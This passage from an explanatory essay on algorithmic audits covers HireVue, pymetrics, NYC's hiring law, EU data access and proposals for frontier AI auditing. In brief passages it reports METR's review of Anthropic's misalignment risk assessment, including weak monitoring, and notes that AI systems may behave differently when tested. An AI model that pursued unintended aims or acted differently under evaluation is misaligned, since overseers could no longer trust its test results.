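The evidence for leverage is still weaker than the evidence from re-audits. Wang and colleagues set out to learn from past successes and relied on employees' memories. Nobody counted how many repairs followed or measured whether they worked. Attention also helped some causes more than others. One interviewee said privacy and bias tests got plenty of support, while the effects of AI on workers got less. Another said excitement over generative AI made more people aware of its risks but gave the business side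 even more momentum.

### Fairness teams since 2022

Twitter's ethics team had unusual success, since the company largely followed its advice on cropping. In November 2022, about a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed nearly the whole team. It was cutting staff in many departments at the time, so the dismissals may not have reflected a judgment of the team's work. Twitter still lost the people best placed to look for other faults or respond to an outside audit.

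More recent evidence comes from small studies. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, many of whom described weak enforcement of ethical standards and uneven support from their organisations. Neither this study nor the one by Duran and colleagues counts the fairness staff at the largest AI companies, so it is unclear whether those teams have grown or shrunk as of 2026. Duran and colleagues also note that they held their interviews while the US political climate favoured responsible AI, and that the work may differ at companies eager to follow a change in that climate.

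## When does an audit become publicity for the company?

A company whose ethics staff lack the authority to order a repair can still answer criticism by paying an outsider to examine the product. Suppose the maker of the selfie-matching software does this after the campaigners publish their figures. It asks an auditor whether the software wrongly rejects fewer than 5 percent of customers. It supplies its own photos, with the same mix of people the campaigners used, and keeps the right to decide what to publish. The auditor reports an error rate of 3 percent, and the company announces that an independent audit found its software accurate, leaving out the 12 percent error rate for darker-skinned women. Although nobody has lied, the company's choice of question, data and summary has hidden the fault.

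Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, who wrote the German Marshall Fund's paper on audit washing, argue that an audit without clear standards gives false assurance and lets a company take credit for work it has not done. They want every audit to answer four questions:

- Who carried it out, with what qualifications, independence and access to data?
- What did it cover: a model alone, or also the people and procedures around it?
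- Why did it take place: to check a legal rule, or to pursue a wider ethical aim?
- How did the auditors reach their result, and by what standard?

The selfie company's announcement answers only the first of these, and only in part.

### What ORCAA examined and what HireVue announced

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview job applicants by video and score them. In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, partly because its software analysed applicants' faces. The following spring HireVue had an audit done by ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and well-known critic of harmful algorithms.

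ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one kind of product, a ready-made assessment for early-career applicants. Algorithms scored applicants on eight qualities, such as adaptability, using their recorded answers and their performance in games. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked applicants, rejected the lowest-ranked and passed the rest to a human reviewer. HireVue (2021) announced the results in a January press release.

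| | ORCAA's report | HireVue's press release |
|---|---|---|
| The case examined | "not necessarily common or representative" of the business | "a representative use case" |
| The main finding | "The assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias | "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias |
| Custom assessments | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| Repairs | Accepted the company's word about their progress | Not mentioned |

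HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in square brackets, so a finding about the audited assessments seems to cover everything it sold.

HireVue has a partial defence, because ORCAA had encouraged it to choose a "challenging" case, and a good result on a hard case is some evidence about easier ones. But the custom assessments were of a different kind. They predicted results such as an applicant's future sales or performance reviews, and a manager's past reviews can carry the manager's prejudices into the model.

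ORCAA's method also limited what it could find. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It then worked with HireVue to rank their concerns and reviewed the company's documents. The report describes how HireVue tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. It does not publish the selection rates, so readers cannot repeat the check.

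HireVue says the audit did lead to changes. The software used to set aside about 5 percent of videos for a person to score, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that this share differed between ethnic groups. Much of the difference came from very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority applicants gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, and the gap closed. It is less clear whether the applicants benefited, because the report does not say whether a human reviewer would have scored them higher or lower than the algorithm did.

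HireVue's best-known change, dropping facial analysis, owed little to the audit. Fortune's headline, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), linked the two, but ORCAA recorded that HireVue had begun to phase out visual analysis before the audit. HireVue credited its own research, which showed that analysing faces added little once the software analysed language well. The November 2019 complaint may also have helped, since the company stopped building the feature into new assessments a few months later.

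The policy researcher Alex Engler, in an article reposted by Low (2021), accused HireVue of using a partial quotation to suggest that the audit had cleared all its products. Engler could not quote the report because HireVue only let people download it if they agreed not to share it. Anyone who accepted these terms could check the press release against the report, but the terms made it harder to publish a correction.

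### The audit of pymetrics

The auditors of pymetrics, another hiring company, had much better access. An employer's successful staff play a set of computer games, and pymetrics trains a model to find applicants who play in a similar way. The company promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how a team from Northeastern University examined that promise in the summer of 2020. They asked five questions:

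1. Does the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying distorted data?
4. Would pymetrics catch a mistake or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Do its assumptions, such as how it fills in missing game results, make the check unreliable?

The company passed the audit. The auditors fed the software distorted data but could not get a biased model past its checks. The software did not prevent employees from releasing an unchecked model, but a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer made this unlikely. Some groups had more missing results than others, but using other methods to fill them in barely changed the outcome.

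The two sides had agreed beforehand on what the auditors would not question. The auditors accepted the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness and did not test combined groups such as Black women or examine whether the games predict job performance. A lottery among many applicants would also satisfy the four-fifths rule, so the result does not show that the company had a good reason to prefer somebody else over a rejected applicant.

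pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. It paid in full before it received the findings, so it could not hold back money over a bad result. The auditors promised to give it 30 days to repair any fault in private before they discussed the fault in public. They kept the right to publish unfavourable results and the final say over the text. They also put the contract and budget online and did not tell the company which tests they would run.

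Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, did not think these precautions were enough. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, and Wilson sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted it. Young and colleagues compare the arrangement with company-funded drug trials. Reviews have found that these trials tend to favour the sponsor even when their methods are sound, partly because of selective publication and biased interpretation. Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the audit paper if the results had gone against the company.

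The contract partly addresses this suspicion, since it allowed the auditors to publish unfavorable findings after 30 days. But the only document the contract required was a report for pymetrics to give its clients, and the two sides agreed to write the paper after the audit had ended. So the suspicion is more reasonable about the paper than about the audit.

Wilson and colleagues defend the arrangement as a model of cooperation that other companies might accept. A black-box test could not have established whether race was an input or whether a client could bypass the check. They also argue that if only unpaid audits count as objective, only people who can afford to work for free will do them, and graduate students would bear part of that cost.

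Both sides have a good case, because they are largely judging different things. The five answers look sound, and the paper has a section on what it did not examine. But Young and colleagues found the phrase "independently audited" in pymetrics's marketing, and an employer deciding whether to buy the product can't learn those limits from that phrase.

### The civil rights audits of Airbnb and Facebook

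Public criticism helped force the audits at Airbnb and Facebook. In a 2015 field experiment on Airbnb, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky found that hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively Black names than identical guests with white names. Black travellers described similar experiences under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack. In 2016 Airbnb hired Laura Murphy, a former head of the ACLU's Washington office, to review its policies.

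When Murphy's report came out that September, Airbnb promised a stronger non-discrimination policy, a permanent team to work on bias, and more listings that guests could book without a host's approval. Critics had wanted Airbnb to hide guests' photos, but it promised only to experiment with making them less prominent. It waited until 2018 to announce that hosts would see a guest's photo only after accepting the booking. Campaigners gained less in court, where a federal judge held in November 2016 that a Black man who had sued Airbnb for discrimination had to take his case to private arbitration because he had accepted the site's terms of service.

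Airbnb later worked with the civil rights group Color Of Change to measure the problem. It reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4 percent of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1 percent for guests perceived as white. These figures cannot be compared with the 2015 experiment, which measured something else, but campaigners now had figures that the company itself had published.

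Murphy also led Facebook's audit, which ran from 2018 to 2020 and produced three public reports. During that time Facebook banned praise of white nationalism and adopted rules against misinformation about voting and the census. It also created the senior civil rights post that Roy Austin Jr. later held. In the final report, the auditors called Facebook's decisions to leave up several posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". They also again asked Facebook to extend the ban on white nationalism to posts that express the ideology without naming it.

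In *Civil Rights Audits as a Counterpublic Strategy* (2023), Jeeyun Sophia Baik and Hamsini Sridharan treat both audits as a way for marginalised groups to put their own account of a platform's responsibilities on the record. That was the main gain for campaigners, who could quote Facebook's own auditors against it after July 2020. But Facebook still decided which recommendations to adopt and when. Campaigners had also spent two years on a process that Facebook could cite whenever somebody asked what it was doing about civil rights.

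### New York's law on hiring tools

A law can take some of these choices away from the company. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must tell applicants about the tool and publish a summary of the audit that compares selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined.

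The last requirement matters because Wilson and colleagues had left combined groups out of the pymetrics audit, reasoning that regulators did not recognise them. In January 2023, HireVue announced an audit that would cover combinations of race and gender at several job levels (HireVue, 2023). The city's proposed rules had thus widened what the audit would examine. But HireVue issued its press release before there were any results, saying that it had hired the consulting firm DCI and that the audits had begun that month.

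Employers published very few audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. It is impossible to say how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An employer with a poor result can withhold the summary and look the same to outsiders as an employer with no such tool.

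Published audits vary in what the auditor did. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covers Eightfold software that scores how well applicants match a job. BABL AI gave the opinion that the bias testing "presented by Company" met the criteria, so it checked the company's test instead of running its own. It states that its fee did not depend on the verdict. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool. Guidehouse also relied on the audited company's figures when it reviewed Meta, but in that case a court could enforce the targets.

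In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department. Even if every call got through, a system that relies on complaints would miss most violations, because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them.

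### Why a threat of exposure can produce silence

The employers who published nothing may have been acting in their own interest. In *Greenwash* (2011), the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell model a company deciding what to reveal about its effect on the environment. They define greenwash as publishing good news while holding back bad news, so that the company looks better than it is.

The company in the model has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly, and it may or may not know the results. It can withhold results but cannot invent them. The public knows only what the company publishes, so when the company is silent about an activity, the public cannot tell whether it doesn't know the result or is hiding it. An activist may audit the company and punish it for having published a success while hiding a failure. A company that has published nothing escapes that punishment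 because it has not greenwashed.

In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a company knows that one of its two products is fair and the other is faulty. It gains 1 point of reputation for a product the public knows is fair and none for a product the public knows is faulty. If it says nothing about a product, it gains points equal to the probability the public assigns to that product being fair. An activist has a 20 percent chance of catching a selective announcement, which would make the company lose 2 points, so the expected penalty is 0.4 points.

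| Public's trust in an unreported product | Publish both results | Publish only the good one, no activist | Publish only the good one, with activist | Publish nothing | Best choice with activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Both results |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Only the good one |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Nothing |

Without an activist, every company publishes only its good result. Under the threat of an audit, a company the public distrusts publishes its bad result too, because the bad result surprises nobody and the good one helps its image a lot. A trusted company publishes neither, because people already assume the best of it, so the public knows less about that company than before. Only a company with moderate public trust keeps greenwashing, and a penalty above 0.5 would stop it too.

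The example keeps the public's trust fixed. In the full model, people become more suspicious of a company's silence when they think it knows its own results. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage companies to measure their environmental performance, because people are likely to conclude that the results are bad if they know a company has them and won't publish them.

Some of these assumptions fit AI well. Companies know more about their products than outsiders do, but they sometimes lack information too. Holstein and colleagues found that teams had learned of serious faults from customers. The assumption that a company cannot invent facts fits less well, because results depend so much on the choice of measure, as with IBM's flattering error rate for its new classifier.

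The activist's power varies greatly between products. The ACLU could test Amazon's face recognition cheaply, but an outsider can't easily test the private model an employer uses to rank applicants. When nobody can check, the expected penalty falls towards zero, and in the example every company then publishes only its good news.

Silence also protects AI companies less than the model implies. Gender Shades named companies for faults in their products, regardless of what the companies had said about those products. A company that fears exposure may therefore do better to restrict testing than to stay quiet. Still, a social media employee told Wang and colleagues that the company was too scared to talk about its fairness work, and that company resembles the model's trusted firm. Campaigners who attack every partial disclosure as washing could lead companies to disclose less.

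### Bietti's reply, and a review with unwelcome findings

Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), accepts that companies engage in ethics washing but argues that the criticism has become careless. Some critics now treat ethics as a communications strategy, or as a rival to political organising. Bietti replies that these critics are adopting the companies' own shallow idea of ethics. Critics also need moral reasoning to explain why a product is wrong, and a company's misuse of it does not make it worthless.

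An audit can be accurate even if the company paid for it or welcomed the result. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, arguing that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", that external auditing is better only with credible standards, and that industry-led standards lack credibility. This is a good reason to distrust a favourable verdict from an auditor the company chose, but a weaker reason to dismiss an unfavourable one, which the company had an incentive to prevent.

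METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published such a verdict on 20 October 2026. The AI developer Anthropic had claimed in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims nobody intended) was low as of July. It engaged METR to review that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence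 suggested.

The terms were worse than those of the pymetrics audit. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. In practice, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor rewording and clarifications but did not change the conclusions. Readers cannot tell from one published review how often a company would use such a veto, because the public may never hear of a blocked review.

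METR got much more access for its next reviews, but the public got less of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check. However, METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. HireVue gave readers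 of its press release no such warning about what ORCAA had left out.

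## What makes a public audit produce change?

METR could publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic because the company gave it access and did not use its veto. Activist auditors have no such agreement and depend on outside pressure. Birhane and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out when that pressure works. They reviewed 341 academic papers, along with audits from journalism, civil society, law firms, consultancies, government and companies' own published reports.

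### What the review counted as impact

Birhane's team looked for any change to the product, the company or the surrounding rules that followed directly from an audit. They relied on what auditors reported and on related news stories.

| Field | Examples reviewed | Effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 341 papers | Often unclear; press coverage; occasional changes to products |
| Journalism | ProPublica, The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to products |
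| Civil society | ACLU, Electronic Frontier Foundation and four others | Lawsuits won, moratoriums, systems abolished |
| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Algorithms dropped and secret contracts disclosed (Foxglove); otherwise unclear |
| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Some influence on policy (ORCAA); otherwise unclear |

Journalists' audits had the most impact. Birhane and colleagues credit them with inspiring lawsuits and regulation, including the government's case over Facebook's housing ads. Campaigners often got results through the courts. In Idaho, for example, the ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities. Law firms' results depended on the client. Foxglove represents people harmed by a system, while Luminos.Law advises companies and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential".

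An audit marked "unclear" in this table may still have led to change. Academics usually publish before a company has had time to respond, and few go back to check. Companies also repair faults without saying so, and a method that relies on news stories will miss those repairs. Some effects are also hard to prove. For example, one study in the review, partly by researchers at a big technology company, examined instant-loan apps in India and may have contributed to Google's decision to restrict the personal data that loan apps could collect.

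The comparison between fields is also lopsided. The researchers searched whole conference proceedings for academic audits, including papers that hardly anyone read, but for journalism they picked two of the most prominent newsrooms. A fair comparison would include small newspapers' audits that nobody followed up. But the search also left out journals such as *Science*, which have published some influential academic audits.

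Famous successes make audits look more effective than they are. Suppose activists carry out 100 audits and 10 lead to repairs. If newspapers cover all 10 successes and only 10 of the failures, a reader who knows only the covered audits will think that half of all audits succeed. Gender Shades is well known partly because the companies responded. Raji, one of the review's five authors, also co-wrote the re-audit that documented this response.

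### Six proposed conditions

Birhane and colleagues concluded that the choice of target and the auditors' goals probably matter more than the technical details of the test. This is a judgement from reading many audits, since they did not measure how much each factor contributed. The best-documented cases allow a rough comparison:

| Case | Rivals named together | Repair likely to help sales | Legal force | Later outside tests | Result |
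|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Far fewer errors on the audited task |
| Google Photos | No | Hardly | No | Yes | Label still blocked eight years later |
| Twitter's cropping | No | Unclear | No | By invitation | Twitter mostly stopped cropping |
| Meta's housing ads | No | No | Yes | Yes | More balanced audiences, lower reach |
| Grok's sexualised images | No | No | Under investigation | Yes | Fewer public images, but private chats still produced them |

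Five cases cannot separate the effects of six conditions. They can show that some conditions are unnecessary or insufficient on their own.

**Naming several rivals.** The timing of Microsoft's and Megvii's releases is still the main evidence that companies fear looking worse than a named rival. But Twitter gave up its cropping software without a named rival, so an audit can produce change without naming several companies. An audit also can't compare rivals when the customer has only one supplier, as the UK police did for their national face search.

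**Press attention.** Coverage brings a fault to the attention of executives, lawyers and politicians who would never read a conference paper. Birhane and colleagues found that academic audits tended to bring the most observable changes when they named a target and were taken up by news outlets, activists or regulators. However, journalists prefer striking results, which companies might have acted on even without coverage. The press covered all five cases in the table, so they cannot show what would have happened without press attention.

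**A public audit is more likely to produce change when the repair also improves sales.** A gender classifier that makes fewer mistakes is a better product for almost every customer, so a manager can approve the work without choosing between fairness and profit. British police chiefs had the opposite incentive, because a fairer threshold for face searches gave them fewer leads. This condition fits the cases well, but activists can do little with it beyond choosing their targets. If they chose only faults that were profitable to fix, they would neglect the ones that companies have least reason to fix unprompted.

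A company can more easily declare a problem solved if nobody has said in advance what would count as a solution. Birhane and colleagues think specific demands make a response more likely, but they found that academics rarely make them. Only 14 percent of abstracts for academic audits of products, models or algorithms even mentioned accountability. If a demand is narrow, though, the company may fix only what it covers, as the large gaps in age estimation suggest.

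A demand can also concern a system's purpose. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts a 2019 study of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of the cost predictions could have approved the software. According to the study, replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

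Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose a system's goal, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. An auditor using black-box tests could answer few of these questions without documents or interviews.

A court or regulator can make ignoring an audit more expensive than acting on it. The strongest evidence is the contrast between Meta's housing ads, which the settlement covered, and its job and credit ads, which it did not. Regulators can also punish companies directly, as Britain's Information Commissioner's Office did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

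A legal duty to be audited is weaker than a legal duty to reach a result, as New York's hiring law showed. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examined the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act require or allow. They warn that traditional auditing firms may dominate this work and replace ambitious methods with standard procedures and tight timetables. Activists' campaigns for compulsory audits could then help create a market for undemanding ones.

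A company has less to gain from a temporary fix if it expects repeated independent tests. Products and their users also keep changing, so one good result soon goes out of date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) therefore argues for continuous monitoring after release. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it.

Frequent testing needs careful statistics. Suppose campaigners test the selfie-matching software every month, and each test has a 5 percent chance of suggesting that the software has got worse when it has not. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

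1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46.

The campaigners could avoid most of these problems by repeating any test with a worrying result before they publish it. But even carefully repeated tests have limited effect without other pressure. Google Photos, for example, kept its block through two rounds of tests by journalists.

### Audits by ordinary users

Several of these cases began when customers noticed something odd. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing and describe four phases: a user spots a fault, tells others, joins them in testing explanations and, ideally, gets a remedy. Many such audits end without a remedy.

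Users can catch faults that a professional team would not think to look for. Shen and colleagues cite a team that had spent many months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". An auditor using a benchmark of faces would miss this error, which a user who attends a mosque would notice at once.

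The method also works for faults unrelated to race or gender. Small-business owners on the review site Yelp worked together to test whether its filter penalised businesses that did not buy advertising. Users of Booking.com investigated its scoring system when hotel ratings did not match what they expected. These users chose what to test and built on one another's findings, so hiring crowdworkers to carry out set tasks would not have produced the same kind of audit.

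Ordinary users' evidence is usually weaker than a planned study's because they post surprising results, ignore unsurprising ones, and seldom keep other conditions the same. In the Twitter case, the company later measured a modest average bias that individual screenshots could not have established. Users are good at finding a fault and drawing attention to it, but someone still has to measure how common it is. Shen and colleagues suggest that experts and platforms could guide users' tests, though a platform that organises an audit of itself could steer it away from awkward questions.

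### How companies keep auditors out

An activist auditor generally needs an account with the company, whose terms of service often forbid automated data collection. In 2021 Facebook used its terms against two groups that had asked volunteers to install browser add-ons and share what they saw.

The first group ran the Ad Observatory at New York University, which used an add-on to collect the political and other ads that Facebook showed to volunteers. Facebook closed the researchers' accounts that August, saying that the add-on compromised users' privacy and citing an order from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission called the claim about its order "inaccurate" and supported the project, as AlgorithmWatch recounts. The researchers said that Facebook had warned them in October 2020 but did not act until hours after it learned that they would also study its role in the attack on the US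 Capitol, according to Gizmodo.

AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin campaign group, ran the second project, in which about 1,500 volunteers shared their Instagram feeds from March 2020. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, which Facebook denied. In May 2021 Facebook said the project broke its terms and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had not threatened to sue and had looked for ways to continue the project without violating privacy.

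Facebook's privacy argument had some basis, because a volunteer's feed contains posts by people who never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted those people's data as soon as it reached the server, and that anyone could check this in its published code. No court ruled on the dispute. AlgorithmWatch stopped the work because, it said, it could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars.

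Companies can also stop supplying data. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Withdrawing a product from public sale, as IBM did with face recognition, similarly limits what auditors can examine. In September 2026, a British expert taskforce concluded that researchers still faced significant barriers to the data they needed to study online harms (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

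### Europe's legal route to the data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that a company cannot cancel by changing its terms. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and Article 40 offers two routes. For data that is already public, researchers apply directly to the company, and researchers at non-profits qualify too. For internal data, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users, a regulator has to approve the request:

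1. The researchers show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They also explain which risk to European society they want to study and why they need the data.
2. They apply to their own national regulator or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for most large platforms is Ireland.
3. The regulator where the platform is based makes the decision. If it agrees, it asks the company for the data on the researchers' behalf.

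The second route opened in October 2025, 20 months late by AlgorithmWatch's count. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator turned them down in February 2026, on five of seven points. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don't succeed* that they could not prove they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided. They had prepared something like a grant application, but the process was a legal procedure that needed university lawyers and security officers.

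They accept that such sensitive data needs strict checks. But if full-time academics who helped test the process beforehand could not get through it, a small campaign group will find it even harder. The Weizenbaum Institute points out that applicants must also request specific data without knowing what a platform collects. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but a conference speaker in September 2026 called these superficial.

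Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on the same conference talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The route for public data has had more effect. The Commission has enforced it by accepting commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fining X.

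These rights will soon extend to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Its new duties apply from January 2027. Researchers could then investigate, for example, how it selects and cites its sources, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). It is less certain that the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. The act gives no access to the face-matching or hiring software that companies sell to police forces and employers.

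### Does the pressure still work?

Recent cases suggest that companies still react to public criticism, at least when a fault is as conspicuous as Grok's was in January 2026. In a less dramatic case, AlgorithmWatch found in September 2025 that several of the AI summaries Google shows above its search results named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. After AlgorithmWatch and other groups complained to the German regulator, summaries on political topics became rarer in AlgorithmWatch's tests. The group's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says the complaint may have caused the drop, but that Google could have had other reasons. The group asked for internal data on how many people still click through to websites, which a black-box test cannot measure.

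The political climate has changed more clearly in the United States. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that can distort a model's answers. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay for its model's removal.

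One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which matches the fault users found in Google's Gemini in 2024. Public criticism of an AI product thus helped justify a government rule, as activists had long hoped it would, but the rule served a different political aim than most fairness campaigners had.

The order still allows companies to test their products for discrimination, and a lender or employer that uses a biased model can still be sued. But the order makes some fixes riskier for a company that sells to the government, because an official might decide that a correction for racial bias encodes an ideology. The order could also strengthen other audits, such as the résumé study by Gao and colleagues, in which most of the newer models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. A critic could now present that result to a federal buyer.

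It is unclear how far the order has changed fairness work inside companies. The interviews by Duran and colleagues cannot settle the question because they date from a more favourable climate. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had dropped its tests or kept them under another name. Europe has also slowed down, with Ragnedda and Ruiu reporting that the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems while officials finish standards and guidance.

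### Independent audits of frontier AI companies

Some researchers want to rely less on embarrassment and more on a permanent auditing profession. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, proposed regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims using confidential information, including the inner workings of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally.

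The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

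These would be commissioned audits, and several safeguards address weaknesses that HireVue's audit exposed. Auditors would set their own measures, disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving to or from an industry job. A conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the US regulator for company accountants can. Who should pay remains unsettled, and the proposal calls for urgent work on arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

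The incentives would come mainly from customers and insurers. Governments could require an audit before they buy a model, and insurers could ask for one before they cover a developer. That might work even when the press has lost interest, but it gives the people affected by a product less say in what auditors look for. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. It has no separate category for unequal treatment of different groups, which is the subject of most activist audits that companies have answered.

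The proposal also asks governments and developers to create "safe harbors" that would protect outsiders who test products in good faith from retaliation, such as the lawsuit AlgorithmWatch feared. Only those who follow established best practices would be protected. An academic team could probably meet that condition, but somebody who notices a fault and posts a few test pictures might not.
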